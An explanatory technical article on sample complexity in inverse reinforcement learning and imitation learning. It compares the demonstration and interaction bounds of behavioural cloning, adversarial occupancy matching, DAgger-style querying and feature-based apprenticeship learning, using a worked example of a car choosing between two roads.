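# Sample complexity and iteration counts in inverse reinforcement learning

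## What inverse reinforcement learning learns and what is counted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent is trying to achieve, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can score. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for "driving well". Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe other applications, including helicopter manoeuvres and the prediction of taxi routes.

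Demonstrations usually take a skilled person's time, so it matters how many a method needs. That depends on whether the user wants a policy that performs as well as the expert, the expert's actual reward, or a reward that still produces good behaviour after the environment changes. A number of demonstrations that is ample for the first aim can be far too small for the other two.

### A town with two roads

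Suppose a car has to reach a depot. From home it can turn left onto the main road or right onto a side street with two stop signs. On either road it can drive on to the depot, where the trip ends, or turn back home. Every move takes a minute. Nine trips in ten begin at home, and the rest begin on the side street.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (home, main road, side street, depot), actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, together with the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In this example, the driver's true reward is −1 for each minute and −1 for each stop sign. A move from home or from the main road therefore earns −1, a move from the side street earns −3,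 and the depot earns nothing.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9, the main road gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 from home, and the side street gives −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7. The horizon is a measure of how far ahead rewards matter. It is the episode length H when that length is fixed, and 1/(1 − γ) under discounting, which is 10 steps here.

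The expert in this town follows the best policy, which is to choose left at home and then drive on from whichever road the car is on. Its expected return over both kinds of trip is 0.9 × (−1.9) + 0.1 × (−3) = −2.01. A demonstration is one recorded trip, such as "home, left; main road, drive on; depot". The learner observes demonstrations but not rewards.

### The loop

Arora and Doshi identify a template that many IRL methods follow. The learner guesses a reward, solves the MDP for the best policy under that guess, compares the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and updates the guess. Each round of these steps is one iteration, and the learner repeats them until the difference in behaviour is small enough.

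For the comparison, many methods use features, which are measurable properties of a state that the reward may depend on. Here the features are minutes and stop signs, and the learner must find a weight for each. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted sums of the features under that policy. The expert's are 1.81 minutes and 0.2 stop signs per trip.

Suppose the learner first guesses a reward of −1 per minute and +1 per stop sign. The best policy under this reward turns right at home, and its feature expectations are 1.81 minutes and 1.82 stop signs. That is far more stop signs than the expert's policy gives, so the learner lowers their weight, say to −0.01. The best policy now turns left and drives on, as the expert does. Its feature expectations match the expert's, so the loop ends after two iterations.

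The true weight was −1, so the learner's estimate is off by a factor of a hundred. The loop doesn't correct this error because it only compares behaviour. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, and that their algorithm need not find the true reward.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Infinitely many reward weights would fit the expert's behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because every policy then has a return of 0 and the expert's is as good as any other. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, now often called the feasible reward set.

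A subtler ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the side street has Φ = 10 and every other state has Φ = 0, turning right at home earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next move, off the side street, incurs a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The two cancel, so the route is still worth −3.7 and the best policy still turns left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such additions always preserve the optimal policy. They also showed that, apart from positive linear rescaling, any other change to the reward can change the optimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

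This would be harmless if the learner recorded the bonus by destination. Many IRL methods instead learn one number per state and action, so they would store 8 for "turn right at home" (−1 plus the bonus of 9). If the side street is then closed, a car that turns right ends up back at home. The learned reward for turning right is still 8 every minute, and the car never incurs the penalty. A planner using this reward turns right forever and gets a true return of −10, while the main road would have given −1.9. No demonstration from before the closure could have exposed the problem.

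Much of the recent theory assumes an expert who acts slightly at random. A soft-optimal policy maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), and it picks action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), where Q is the value of taking the action, V is the value of the state and β is the strength of the bonus. This assumption helps because a soft-optimal driver takes the side street now and then, and how rarely that happens gives information about the penalty for a stop sign.

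It does not remove shaping, though. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under fixed dynamics the reward can still change in some directions without changing the soft-optimal policy. Potential shaping produces some of these directions, and reward changes at unreachable states produce others. No number of demonstrations can determine the reward along them. A unique reward can still be chosen by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares reward from those consistent with the expert. This gives the statistical analysis a well-defined target, but no reason to think that the expert had this reward.

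### Three costs

The demonstration complexity of a method is the number of demonstrations that suffices, or is necessary, to reach a target accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The second measure is the number of iterations, and the third, interaction complexity, is the number of episodes the learner itself must run in the environment. Interaction complexity was zero in the town, since the learner knew the dynamics and could plan without driving. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation had similar requirements. It used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style, then 30 iterations, each of which solved a discretised version of the problem.

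Behavioural cloning avoids the loop. It learns a policy by predicting the expert's actions from states, with no reward, planning or interaction, but it needs more demonstrations when the ones it has leave states uncovered. Adversarial imitation learning, by contrast, alternates between learning a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improving a policy under that reward, usually by trial and error in the environment. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They found that it needed little expert data, but about as much interaction as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

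*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL could learn most of the standard simulated-robot tasks from about 200 recorded expert steps, taken from four demonstrations, but could need as many as 25 million practice steps of its own. The paper's method reuses experience from earlier policies and reduced the number of practice steps by a factor of ten on average.

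The same trade-off appears in theory. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) includes a comparison in which one model-based adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning by a factor of √H when the expert is deterministic, but must run a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the effort needed to run an episode, which is close to nothing in a simulator and considerable on a real road.

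Iteration counts are also hard to compare across algorithms. An iteration of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a whole MDP, while an iteration of GAIL makes one small update to the policy. The meaning of "sample complexity" varies even more. Arora and Doshi use it for the number of demonstrated trajectories. In the online setting of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024), it means the number of episodes of interaction in which expert feedback is available.

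### What counts as accurate

Papers also differ in the quantity they drive below ε.

| Criterion | What has to be small | Measuring it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation gap | The expert's expected return minus the learner's, under the true reward | The true reward |
| Feature-matching error | The distance between the two policies' feature expectations | The features |
| Distance between trajectory distributions | The Kullback–Leibler divergence or squared Hellinger distance between the probabilities of whole trajectories | Both policies' action probabilities |
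| Reward error | The difference between true and inferred rewards, or their weights | The true reward |
| Loss under new dynamics | In the changed environment, the best achievable return minus that of the policy planned from the inferred reward | The true reward and the new dynamics |

The weight of −0.01 per stop sign scores zero, which is perfect, on the first three criteria. Its reward error is 0.99. For the last criterion, suppose a traffic jam holds cars on the main road for another minute half the time. Under the true reward, the main road is still better, with a return from home of −2.64 against −3.7 for turning right. But a planner using the −0.01 weight barely penalizes stop signs, so it turns right and loses 1.06. Villin and colleagues use the worst such loss over a set of dynamics and include the entropy bonus in the return.

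A bound on one criterion sometimes bounds another. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the imitation gap is at most the length of the weight vector times the feature-matching error. A small imitation gap does not guarantee a small feature-matching error, however, since two quite different routes can have the same return. Reward error is the most misleading of the five criteria. Arora and Doshi note that rescaling a reward changes its values but not the optimal policy, whereas two rewards that differ in only a few entries can produce very different behaviour. A common refinement, used in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), weights the error by how much each direction of the reward affects behaviour.

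Often only one kind of measure is available. Abbeel and Ng could not compute an imitation gap for their simulated drivers because nobody had written down a true reward for them, so they could only compare feature averages. For a demonstrator who was trying to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117, compared with 0.133 for the learner, and the middle-lane feature averaged 0.467, compared with 0.320 for the learner. Whether these averages are close enough depends on how much the demonstrator cared about lanes.

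A bound of "1/ε demonstrations" means little without knowing what ε measures. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n in the number n of demonstrations. Ignoring constants, reducing the squared error to 0.1 therefore takes about 10 demonstrations, while reducing the error itself to 0.1 takes about 100. The scale of the reward matters too. The same lower bound for behavioural cloning is proportional to H²/ε when the reward is at most 1 per step, and to H/ε when it is at most 1 for the whole episode, as in Li and colleagues' table.

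### Three senses of generalisation

All of these numbers depend on how well the learner generalises, a word that covers three separate problems.

One is the statistical problem of estimating the expert's average behaviour from a finite sample. With five demonstrations from the town, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five begin at home. The sample then averages 1.9 minutes and no stop signs, while the true averages are 1.81 minutes and 0.2 stop signs.

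A learned reward can also generalize from visited states to unvisited ones. After those five trips, a behavioural clone has no data for the side street. If it tosses a coin there, its imitation gap is about 0.09. An IRL learner can do better if it assumes that the reward depends only on which road the car is on. The expert did not turn back from the main road, so being at home cannot be worth more than being at the depot, and turning back from the side street cannot increase the reward either. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument using a robot crossing a city. A learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs helps the robot at an intersection the expert never visited, where copying a right turn does not.

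The last is transfer from one environment to another, as with the jam and the closed street. The usual argument for IRL is that a reward still applies after such changes and a policy does not, which holds if the reward is the right one. In both examples above, a cloned policy that kept turning left would have done better than a policy optimized for the inferred reward.

Arora and Doshi warn that users may be tempted to train a learner that can extrapolate on fewer examples, which can increase the error in the inferred reward. This error can go unnoticed, as it does in the town example if the learner starts at the true weights, −1 and −1, and trains on the five trips from home. Each update adds the difference between the sample's feature averages and the feature expectations of the learner's policy. This adds 0.09 to the weight on minutes and subtracts 0.2 from the weight on stop signs every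 round. After eleven rounds the weights are −0.01 and −3.2, which imply that the driver would spend 320 minutes to avoid one stop sign. Yet the learner's policy has matched the expert's throughout, including on the side street that was missing from the training data.

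## Why unseen states limit learning from few demonstrations

The behavioural clone in the town had to guess on the side street because none of its five demonstrations started there. Suppose a learner copies the expert in every state in its demonstrations and guesses elsewhere. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit is enough to learn that action, so all the learner's mistakes occur in states it has never seen. How often it makes them depends on how probable those states are.

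### The chance of meeting an unseen state

For a single decision, a state that occurs with probability p is missing from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that the sample lacks this state and the next draw produces it is therefore p(1 − p)ᴺ. Summing over all states gives the expected missing mass, the average probability that the next draw is a state not yet seen.

Common states add little to this sum because the sample almost always includes them, and very rare states add little because they hardly ever come up. A state contributes most when p = 1/(N + 1), where p(1 − p)ᴺ is at most 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. With S states, the missing mass is therefore at most S/(eN). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound with a slightly looser constant, 4/9 in place of 1/e.

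With 1,000 equally likely states, 1,000 samples leave 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the probability unseen. Bringing that below 1% takes about 4,600 samples.

Equal probabilities are a fairly easy case. Suppose instead that one state accounts for 78% of draws and the other 999 share the rest equally. After 4,600 samples the missing mass is still 8%, and the general bound guarantees less than 1% only after about 36,800. Driving is probably closer to this second case, with long stretches of ordinary road and many rare situations.

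### How one mistake leads to others

In a sequence of decisions, the states a learner reaches depend on its earlier actions. After a mistake, it may reach a state the expert never visits, where it has no data and is likely to err again, a problem known as compounding errors.

Rajaraman and colleagues give a simple way to estimate this loss. Suppose that in a task of H steps, the learner errs with probability q at each step while still on the expert's path, and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. It makes that mistake at step t with probability q(1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. If the reward per step is at most 1, the expected loss is at most the smaller of H and qH². With q at one in 10,000 and a reward of 1 per step, the learner loses about 0.5 on average over 100 steps and about 48 over 1,000 steps. If each mistake lost only the reward of its own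 step, the expected losses would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, derived guarantees of this kind for experts who may act at random. Their learner trains one classifier per time step. If each classifier disagrees with the expert's action with probability at most q, the imitation gap for any expert is at most 2√q·H²·Rmax, where Rmax is the largest reward in a single step. For a nearly optimal expert, they prove a second bound of 4q·H³·Rmax plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum.

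No policy can lose more than H·Rmax, so the first bound is informative only when √q is below 1/(2H). If the expert is optimal, the second bound is smaller in exactly that range, despite its extra factor of H.

Good experts are easier to imitate. If an optimal expert chooses between two actions with equal probability, both must be optimal, so a classifier that always picks the same one loses nothing even though it disagrees with the expert half the time. A poor expert may randomize between a good action and a bad one, so the learner's performance depends on which it copies. With an optimal expert, halving the error rate halves the bound on the loss, whereas the general bound halves only when the error rate falls to a quarter.

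Rajaraman and colleagues combine the two ideas above for a deterministic expert. The missing mass makes q roughly S/N, so the expected imitation gap of behavioural cloning is at most of order SH²/N. Ignoring constants, with S = 1,000 states and H = 100 steps, it takes ten million demonstrations to bring this bound down to 1, out of a possible loss of 100.

They also prove that no other method can improve on this order in the worst case without further assumptions. Their hard example has one bad state that gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward and leads to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state. Most states in this distribution have probability 1/(N + 1), the value that makes the missing mass largest. Every other action leads to the bad state. The learner keeps reaching states missing from the demonstrations,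 and one wrong action there leaves it without reward for the rest of the episode.

Letting the learner question the expert during its own episodes does not help here. Once the learner departs from the expert's action, it is stuck in the bad state, where the expert's answers are useless. It therefore learns no more from N episodes of questions than from N demonstrations.

Knowing the dynamics does help, because the learner can then predict where each action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues use this knowledge in an algorithm called Mimic-MD, which splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In other states, it chooses actions so that its episodes passing through those unfamiliar states visit states and actions about as often as the second half of the demonstrations does. Its gap is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N, which improves on cloning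 by a factor of √H, or ten for a 100-step task. They also show that no method can guarantee better than SH/N. In the example behind that limit, each episode stays in its starting state, so knowing where actions lead doesn't help the learner work out which one the expert would choose.

### When the horizon penalty shrinks

The factor H² depends on Rajaraman and colleagues' assumption that the expert may follow a different policy at every time step. What the expert did in a state at step 3 is then no guide to what it will do there at step 4. Most practical learners, however, use one policy for all steps.

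*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses behavioural cloning for any finite set of policies Π that contains the expert's policy (an assumption called realisability), when the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. The learner chooses the policy in Π with the lowest log loss, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities the policy assigns to the expert's actions. This is the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely.

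For a deterministic expert, the imitation gap is then at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of demonstrations. This bound depends on the horizon only through R and |Π|.

The proof avoids compounding errors by counting whole trajectories instead of steps. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert visit the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that an episode contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the expert's demonstrations give direct evidence about it. Disagreement lowers an episode's return by at most R. The older analysis multiplied an average error per step by H to cover a whole episode, although its bound on that average was no smaller than the bound log loss gives for the whole episode.

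This is consistent with the SH²/N result. With S states and A actions, there are Aˢ possible policies if the same policy is used at every step, so log|Π| is S·log A. If the policy can differ at each step, log|Π| is H times larger. For 1,000 states, two actions and 100 steps, log|Π| is about 693 with a single policy and 69,300 with separate ones. If the reward at each step is at most 1, then R = H, and the gap with separate policies is again of order SH²/N, apart from a factor of log A.

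In the hard example above, N demonstrations of H steps contain NH draws from the distribution over states. A learner with a single policy can learn from all of them, so it misses a given rare state with probability about e⁻ᴴ. A learner with a separate policy for each step has only N draws per step, so it misses that state at a given step with probability about e⁻¹.

Here is how the guarantees compare when each step earns between 0 and 1. Constants and logarithms of N and δ are left out.

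| Setting | Order of the imitation gap |
|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | SH²/N |
| The same, with known dynamics (Mimic-MD) | The smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N |
| Deterministic expert, any class Π that contains it, log loss | H·log\|Π\|/N |
| Stochastic expert, any class Π that contains it, log loss | √(σ²·log\|Π\|/N) + H·log\|Π\|/N |

In the last row, σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most H² here. When σ² is large, the error falls only as 1/√N, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra prove that this rate is unavoidable in general, even with a class of just two policies.

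Yet Rajaraman and colleagues prove a rate of almost 1/N for stochastic experts too. Their result bounds the gap in value between expert and learner averaged over possible datasets, while the other result bounds the gap for a single dataset with high probability. Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1, and the learner copies the frequencies it has seen. After 100 observations, the learner's probability of choosing the better action is typically off by five percentage points in either direction, which makes the gap about 0.05. For a single dataset, the typical gap shrinks as 1/√N. Averaged over many possible datasets, the errors cancel and the expected gap is exactly zero. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine guarantees and lists the one by Rajaraman and colleagues as the only one that holds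 on average instead of with high probability. The high-probability kind matters more to someone who can collect demonstrations only once.

Realisability, meaning that the policy class contains a policy matching the expert, matters just as much. Without it, a cloning method that counts wrong actions can incur a loss of order RH times the smallest achievable error rate, however much data it has. A stricter measure of mismatch, which compares whole trajectories, removes the factor of H, but it can be large even when the error per step is small.

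The paper's experiments are consistent with this account. Foster, Block and Misra trained clones with the same network architecture as the expert and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at most 1. The gap between clone and expert did not grow noticeably with the horizon in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, but longer bracket sequences also required a more complex network to represent the expert, so log|Π| was effectively rising with H.

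### Matching where the expert goes

None of these bounds gives a useful guarantee for a learner with only a few demonstrations. With 1,000 states, two actions and 95% confidence, the log-loss bound for a single policy falls below R, the most a learner could lose, only after about 5,600 demonstrations. Yet adversarial imitation learning often works with one demonstration.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, compared the two approaches on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their adversarial method matches the policy's occupancy at each step as closely as possible to that of the demonstrations. With a single demonstration, the average imitation gaps were as follows.

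| Method | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| Occupancy matching | 16 | −6 | 33 | −32 |

Cloning did slightly better on the shortest task and far worse on the others. Even with ten demonstrations, its gap over 1,000 steps was about 1,400. The gap grows by more than episode length alone would explain, since the clone's loss per step also rises from about 0.03 to about 3.

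Xu and colleagues explain the advantage with a small example that has two good states and an inescapable bad one. Episodes last two steps and start in either good state with equal probability. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to either good state with equal probability. The other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state. Suppose the learner has two demonstrations that both start in the first good state, and one stays there while the other moves to the second.

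A clone has no data on the second good state at step 1, so it picks an action there at random. It starts in that state half the time and picks the wrong action in half of those cases. A wrong action loses the full reward of 2, so the gap is 0.5. An occupancy matcher has no data on that state either, and its mismatch at step 1 is the same whichever action it takes there. But a wrong action leads to the bad state at step 2, which no demonstration visits. If the matcher takes the expert's action with probability β, the total mismatch is 2 − β. This is smallest at β = 1, so the matcher learns the expert's action without any data on that state at step 1.

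The same reasoning would apply to the side street in the town. A car that turns back toward home from there is still on the main road after two minutes, but every car in the demonstrations has reached the depot by then. A learner with a map would therefore drive on.

Xu and colleagues extend this to a class of problems in which every wrong action leads permanently to a bad state, and the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other. Occupancy matching then recovers the expert's action at every step but the last, where no later steps remain to guide it. The gap is of order min{1, √(S/N)} regardless of the horizon. In a test with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 998.9 of a possible 1,000 and occupancy matching lost 0.7. The estimate of the expert's occupancy had a total error of about 1,895 out of a maximum of 2,000, but the learner only needed to find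 out which states the expert avoids, and one demonstration was enough for that.

The advantage depends on mistakes having visible consequences. Xu and colleagues also show that when every episode stays in its starting state, whatever the learner does, the gap of occupancy matching can again grow in proportion to the horizon, as H√(S/N). Matching can even do worse than copying. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, but four of ten demonstrations start in the first and six in the second. To match the observed 40%, the learner may take the wrong action in the first state a fifth of the time, even though it has seen the expert act there four times. Copying the expert would produce no mistakes in either state. Mimic-MD avoids this problem because it always copies the expert in states it has seen.

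Hopper resembles the favourable class, since an episode ends when the robot falls over. However, the theory assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. In the experiments, the learner had to estimate its own occupancy by acting in the environment, which required additional episodes.

### When it helps to ask the expert

A more direct remedy for unseen states is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. The best-known such method is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011.

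In the theory so far, querying the expert during training plays a surprisingly small role. Foster, Block and Misra show that when the policy class contains the expert, no online method can improve on log-loss cloning for every class. Queries can still help in particular cases. If each step has its own policy, a version of DAgger replaces R, the maximum total reward in an episode, in the bound with the most reward that a single wrong action can lose when the expert takes over afterwards. That loss could be small in a driving task where one bad turn is easy to correct. In Rajaraman and colleagues' hard example, it is the reward of the whole remaining episode, which is why queries gained nothing there.

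Two papers from 2026 find much larger benefits by dropping assumptions behind this result. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who makes random errors, following a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and some noise distribution otherwise. The learner has to do as well as the good policy, so reproducing the expert's noisy behavior is not enough.

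Learning a good policy from recorded demonstrations alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon H. If each step has an η = 5% chance of error, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no error. An early error can also lead to states that the good policy would never visit, after which the rest of the demonstration is of little use. For a deterministic good policy, Sriraman and colleagues' bound multiplies the usual requirement by (1 − η)^(−H−2), which is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. They prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner knows the noise exactly.

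When the learner queries the expert online, the expert's errors affect its answers but not where the learner goes next, so they do not carry over into later steps. If the learner knows the noise, the number of rounds it needs grows only as H². If the good policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action, the number of rounds does not depend on H, and the learner does not need to know the noise. Both bounds apply to the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, which for a deterministic expert limits the imitation gap as a fraction of R.

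Sriraman and colleagues tested this on small language models that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with 20% probability and made everything after the first error random. Their online method still reached perfect accuracy, while cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions. An existing online method also failed. It sampled the student's answers, whereas theirs always took the student's most likely token. Queries therefore help less if the student's own randomness keeps causing errors.

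Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, instead drop realisability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Their learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected return from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be far simpler than the policy. For example, an expert may choose among equally good actions according to some intricate habit, which a learner that copies the policy has to learn even though it makes no difference to the return.

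The OVI algorithm learns a policy one time step at a time. It runs the policy it has built so far, asks the expert for actions in the states it reaches, and finds the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the policy's. It then repeatedly shifts the policy towards actions with high values under the functions it finds. The number of queries depends on the number of candidate value functions and not on the number of policies or states, but the proven bound grows steeply as the target error ε shrinks, at 1/ε⁴ in general and 1/ε² for convex classes. Without queries, the learner may need on the order of S/ε demonstrations, even if episodes last two steps and there are only two candidate value functions.

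Viano and colleagues trained learners with 2 to 64 neurons per layer to imitate a 64-neuron expert in four standard control tasks. Behavioral cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 neurons per layer. Both got worse as the networks shrank, and OVI outperformed them at the smaller sizes.

One of their negative results is directly relevant to IRL. They construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the true reward exactly but not the dynamics, and can query the expert during learning. The learner can still need on the order of S/ε rounds of interaction, because it knows which states are worth reaching but not which actions lead to them.

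## How reward features reduce the number of demonstrations

Behavioural cloning has to learn what to do in every state the learner may reach, so its bounds grow with the number of states or the size of the policy class. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of k state features, w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). The learner knows the features, each of which is between 0 and 1. It doesn't know the weights, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

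The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the discounted sum that defines a policy's return. The return is then w·μ, the sum over the k features of each weight times its feature expectation. In the town, the weights of −1 per minute and −1 per stop sign give −1 × 1.81 − 1 × 0.2 = −2.01, the same return as before.

Two policies with the same k feature expectations therefore have the same return, even if they pass through entirely different states. If the learner's expectations are within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, the imitation gap is at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the length of w is at most 1 here.

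The learner therefore needs only k averages from the demonstrations. The accuracy of an average depends on how much the quantity varies from one demonstration to the next, not on how many different states contributed to it. The learner still has to act in states it has never seen, but it can plan what to do there because Abbeel and Ng assume that it knows the dynamics.

### Abbeel and Ng's bound

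Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 gives a number of demonstrations, m, that is enough to keep the imitation gap at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof allows an error of ε/2 from sampling and ε/2 from the loop, which stops once its policy's feature expectations are within ε/2 of the sample averages.

The discounted sum of a feature over one demonstration lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent values in that range differs from the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2τ²m).

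By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k averages misses is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m).

The return argument needs a Euclidean distance, so the proof has to convert. If every feature expectation is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the squared errors add up to at most k × ε²/(4k), and the distance is at most ε/2. In the scaled units this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting the failure probability equal to δ and solving for m gives

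m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

When γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. For ε = 1, a tenth of that, and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12,000 demonstrations with 10 features and about 100,000 with 64. Each demonstration can be cut off after 44 steps, because this changes a discounted sum by less than 0.1.

### Removing the factor k

Most of the growth from 12,000 to 100,000 comes from the conversion to Euclidean distance, which requires each average to be more accurate as k increases. Syed and Schapire (2007) avoid this conversion in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Their weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the error in the return is a weighted average of the feature errors. It cannot exceed the largest feature error, so controlling that error is enough.

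Syed gives the full proof in his dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010). Each feature now has to be accurate to within ε′, whatever k is. The features run from −1 to 1, which doubles the range of the discounted sums, and Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound gives a failure probability of 2k·exp(−m(ε′(1 − γ))²/2). Setting this equal to δ yields

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

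The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for inexact planning and other approximations. The proof replaces the true averages with sample averages twice, allowing an error of ε′ each time, and the loop accounts for the remaining third. Ignoring the approximations, the bound is about 10,800 demonstrations for 10 features and 14,000 for 64.

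The Euclidean argument gives a looser bound than necessary because it covers weight vectors that the assumptions rule out. For example, a vector with a weight of 1/8 on each of 64 features has length 1, so Cauchy–Schwarz allows for it, but its weights add up to 8, which exceeds the assumed limit.

Syed and Schapire believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that their analysis also applies to the older projection algorithm, and they do not present the smaller number of demonstrations as an advantage of their own algorithm, which updates the weights by multiplication. Their belief is easy to check when some mixture of policies attains the sample averages exactly, the case for which Abbeel and Ng print a full proof. The loop's error can still be measured in the Euclidean norm, while the sampling error only has to be at most ε/2 in each feature. This gives Theorem 2 without the factor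 k.

The two papers scale features and weights differently, which affects the comparison. With non-negative weights, the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know can include each of the k features and its negative, plus a feature that is always zero, for 2k + 1 features. Syed and Schapire show that this larger set covers every reward the older scaling allows.

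| Bound (γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Syed and Schapire | 10,800 | 14,000 |
| Syed and Schapire, with 2k + 1 features | 12,100 | 15,400 |
| Theorem 2 without the Euclidean step for sampling error | 1,200 | 1,600 |

With ten features of unknown sign, the newer bound is no better than the old one. The figure in the last row is one-ninth of Syed and Schapire's. A factor of four comes from the narrower range of the features, and a factor of 2.25 comes from splitting ε into two parts instead of three.

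Knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward can replace demonstrations altogether. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, three features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and constantly went off the road. The projection algorithm reproduced all of this behavior. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions, both with these demonstrations and with none.

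### What the experiments needed

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, which equaled 1 when the agent was inside it. About one region in ten had a positive reward, and moves failed 30% of the time. The learner received trajectories from an optimal expert and had to perform well without knowing which regions had rewards.

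They compared it with three forms of cloning. One copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either taking the expert's most frequent action there or choosing actions at random in proportion to how often the expert took them there. These regional rules did better than cell-by-cell copying when data was scarce but never reached the expert's performance, because the best action varies within a region.

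The IRL learner approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than any of the clones needed. A version that knew in advance which regions had rewards needed fewer still. This agrees in direction with Theorem 2, where reducing 64 features to about six lowers the required number of demonstrations from 100,000 to about 6,600. The experiment used a discount of 0.99, but this does not change the figures for a 10% error, because the bound depends on the discount only through ε(1 − γ), the error as a fraction of the largest possible return.

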